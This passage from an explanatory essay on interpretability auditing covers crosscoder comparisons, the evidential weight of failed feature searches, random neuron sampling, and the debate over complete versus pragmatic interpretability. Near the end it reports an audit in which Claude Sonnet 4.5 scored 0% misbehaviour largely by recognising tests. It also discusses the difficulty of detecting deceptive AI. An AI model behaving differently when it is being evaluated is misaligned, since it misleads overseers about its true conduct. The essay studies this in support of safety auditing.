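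Reserving latents doesn't remove this problem. The researchers decide in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, and training will fill them with something. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. It found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier methods did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

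They therefore checked the real features in another way, by training a separate linear map to translate activations from one model to the other. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, then amplified the feature in both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were. If the translated direction had a very different effect, the feature was probably exclusive to one model, although the linear map could also have been poor. More of the reserved latents than of an ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents received the highest exclusivity score.

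Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that false positives do less harm than missed faults in a safety audit, but they still take time to check. Anthropic acknowledges that one comparison can flag thousands of features and that only a small fraction may matter. Checking 3,000 features at ten minutes each would take an auditor 500 hours.

Comparing two models also can't reveal a fault they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. If they had compared that model with Qwen, the feature would probably have been among the shared latents. Many CLIP models are vulnerable to misleading text in images, so comparing two of them might not reveal this weakness.

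Researchers can also find unexpected features without comparing models. Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron and several biased associations by browsing CLIP's neurons. Comparison is most useful when someone has already examined the older model thoroughly. In a first audit, the features that both models share need as much attention as those found in only one.

### What is a negative result worth?

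CLIP may be able to recognize San Francisco even if researchers can't find a San Francisco neuron. An auditor can test this ability directly by giving CLIP photos of the city. Searching inside the model is a way to check whether the neuron exists, and the more likely the search was to find such a neuron, the stronger the evidence from a failed search that there isn't one.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a model has a certain feature, and the search finds such features with probability r when they exist. If the search never gives false positives, then the probability that the feature exists after the search has found nothing is

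p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The table shows two starting points. The second might apply when the model has already shown the matching ability.

| Chance of finding an existing feature | Probability it exists after a failed search, starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 92% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

If CLIP clearly recognizes a city, it probably has a feature for that city even if a search that works 90% of the time fails to find one. An auditor who looks only for single neurons will probably succeed much less often.

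To estimate r, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such cases for deception, because it is hard to find examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Such cases are easier to find for places in CLIP. An auditor could choose 50 other cities that CLIP recognizes and run the same search for each. If the search finds units for 20 of them, r is about 40%, though r may be lower for cities that are rarer in the training data.

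Rare features are particularly easy to miss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE that found 13 million features in the language model Claude. Some represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places and concluded that Claude probably has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE found. He compared the rest to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. His estimate assumes that each place has its own feature, but Claude might instead represent places by combining more general features. Either way, a coffee shop's absence from the SAE's latents is almost no evidence that Claude lacks information about it.

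Rarity also makes it hard to measure how often a known feature misses its subject. Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 short pieces of text for examples of four concepts that its features seemed to represent. Claude didn't find enough examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to test the feature for it.

### What does a checklist leave out?

An auditor who checks a model against a list of expected concepts can find no problem with any of them and still miss a fault. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish looking for human concepts in a network from starting with the network's parts and working out what they do. They argue that the second approach is necessary because models often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of. For example, image models have learned to recognize certain fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. An auditor might check for fins, scales and water, but probably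 wouldn't think to check for fingers.

An auditor can supplement the list by inspecting neurons at random. If 24 of the 2,560 neurons in a layer make a harmful association, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in the sample can therefore be about 95% confident that the layer has fewer than 24 such neurons, provided that people would recognize one when they saw it. This doesn't rule out a single serious fault or harmful associations spread over many neurons.

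Instead of reporting that a feature is absent, an auditor could report what the search covered and how well it worked. These examples use invented results:

| Instead of | The auditor could report |
|---|---|
| "The model has no San Francisco feature." | The search covered one layer and three SAEs. It found 20 of 50 other cities that the model recognizes. The model identified San Francisco in 160 of 200 photos. |
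| "The model has no harmful associations." | None of the 40 associations on the list changed the model's choice of caption. People also inspected 300 random neurons and could not interpret 18 of them. |
| "Only the new model has this feature." | The feature passed the same test in three training runs on the new model. No match appeared in the old model, where the method finds 70% of features known to be present. |

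Such a report would also show the next auditor where to start, for example with the 18 neurons that nobody could interpret.

### Should researchers aim for a complete account?

Only a complete account of a model could fully justify the claim that the model lacks a feature. Researchers disagree about whether to aim for such an account.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should try to understand models thoroughly. Future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and understanding why a method works makes it easier to tell whether it will keep working. According to the essay, researchers who thoroughly understand small models can expect to find recurring patterns that help with larger ones, so its strategy depends partly on universality.

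It also proposes a demanding test for features. Researchers would write an explanation of when each feature activates, use the explanations to predict the activations, and then replace the model's real activations with the predictions. If the explanations were complete, the model would perform as well as before. For CLIP, this test would expose an incomplete label, such as one for a "Ghana" neuron that covers flags but omits the neuron's weaker responses to people. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

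Researchers have made progress on easier tests. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour of a language model involved over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The essay reports that newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that researchers trained to be easy to interpret.

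One reader replied that no one can fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Auditors face the same difficulty with negative results.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for aiming at useful partial understanding of models. The team thinks near-complete understanding is far out of reach, partly because SAEs still leave significant errors when they reconstruct activations. It had also expected classifiers built on SAE latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building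 a dataset. To study how a model represents San Francisco, for example, they would collect labelled photos and train a probe.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of prompts, and subtracting it from the activations raised the rate to about 8%. They understood only a small part of the model, but that was enough to show that the 0% result was misleading.

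The usefulness of a partial account depends on what it leaves out. Rob Wiblin introduces a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, with the idea that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. If each check has an independent 10% chance of missing a detectable concept, three checks will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But more checks won't find the 10% of concepts that the method can't detect.

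*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) asks about such gaps, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Others doubted this was practical. One said that existing explanations cover only small parts of a model and account for at most 20 to 50% of those parts. Another pointed out that a latent may not mean quite what its label suggests, so even the part researchers think they understand could have hidden content.

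*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging research mainly by its practical results. It argues that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. But the DeepMind team also accepts tests of understanding, such as using a hypothesis to predict what will happen when researchers change a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat a description of a feature as a hypothesis until predictions based on it have proved correct. They cite earlier work that tested an explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors by replacing parts of them with handmade versions. That work explained a few neurons fairly completely without having to explain the whole network.
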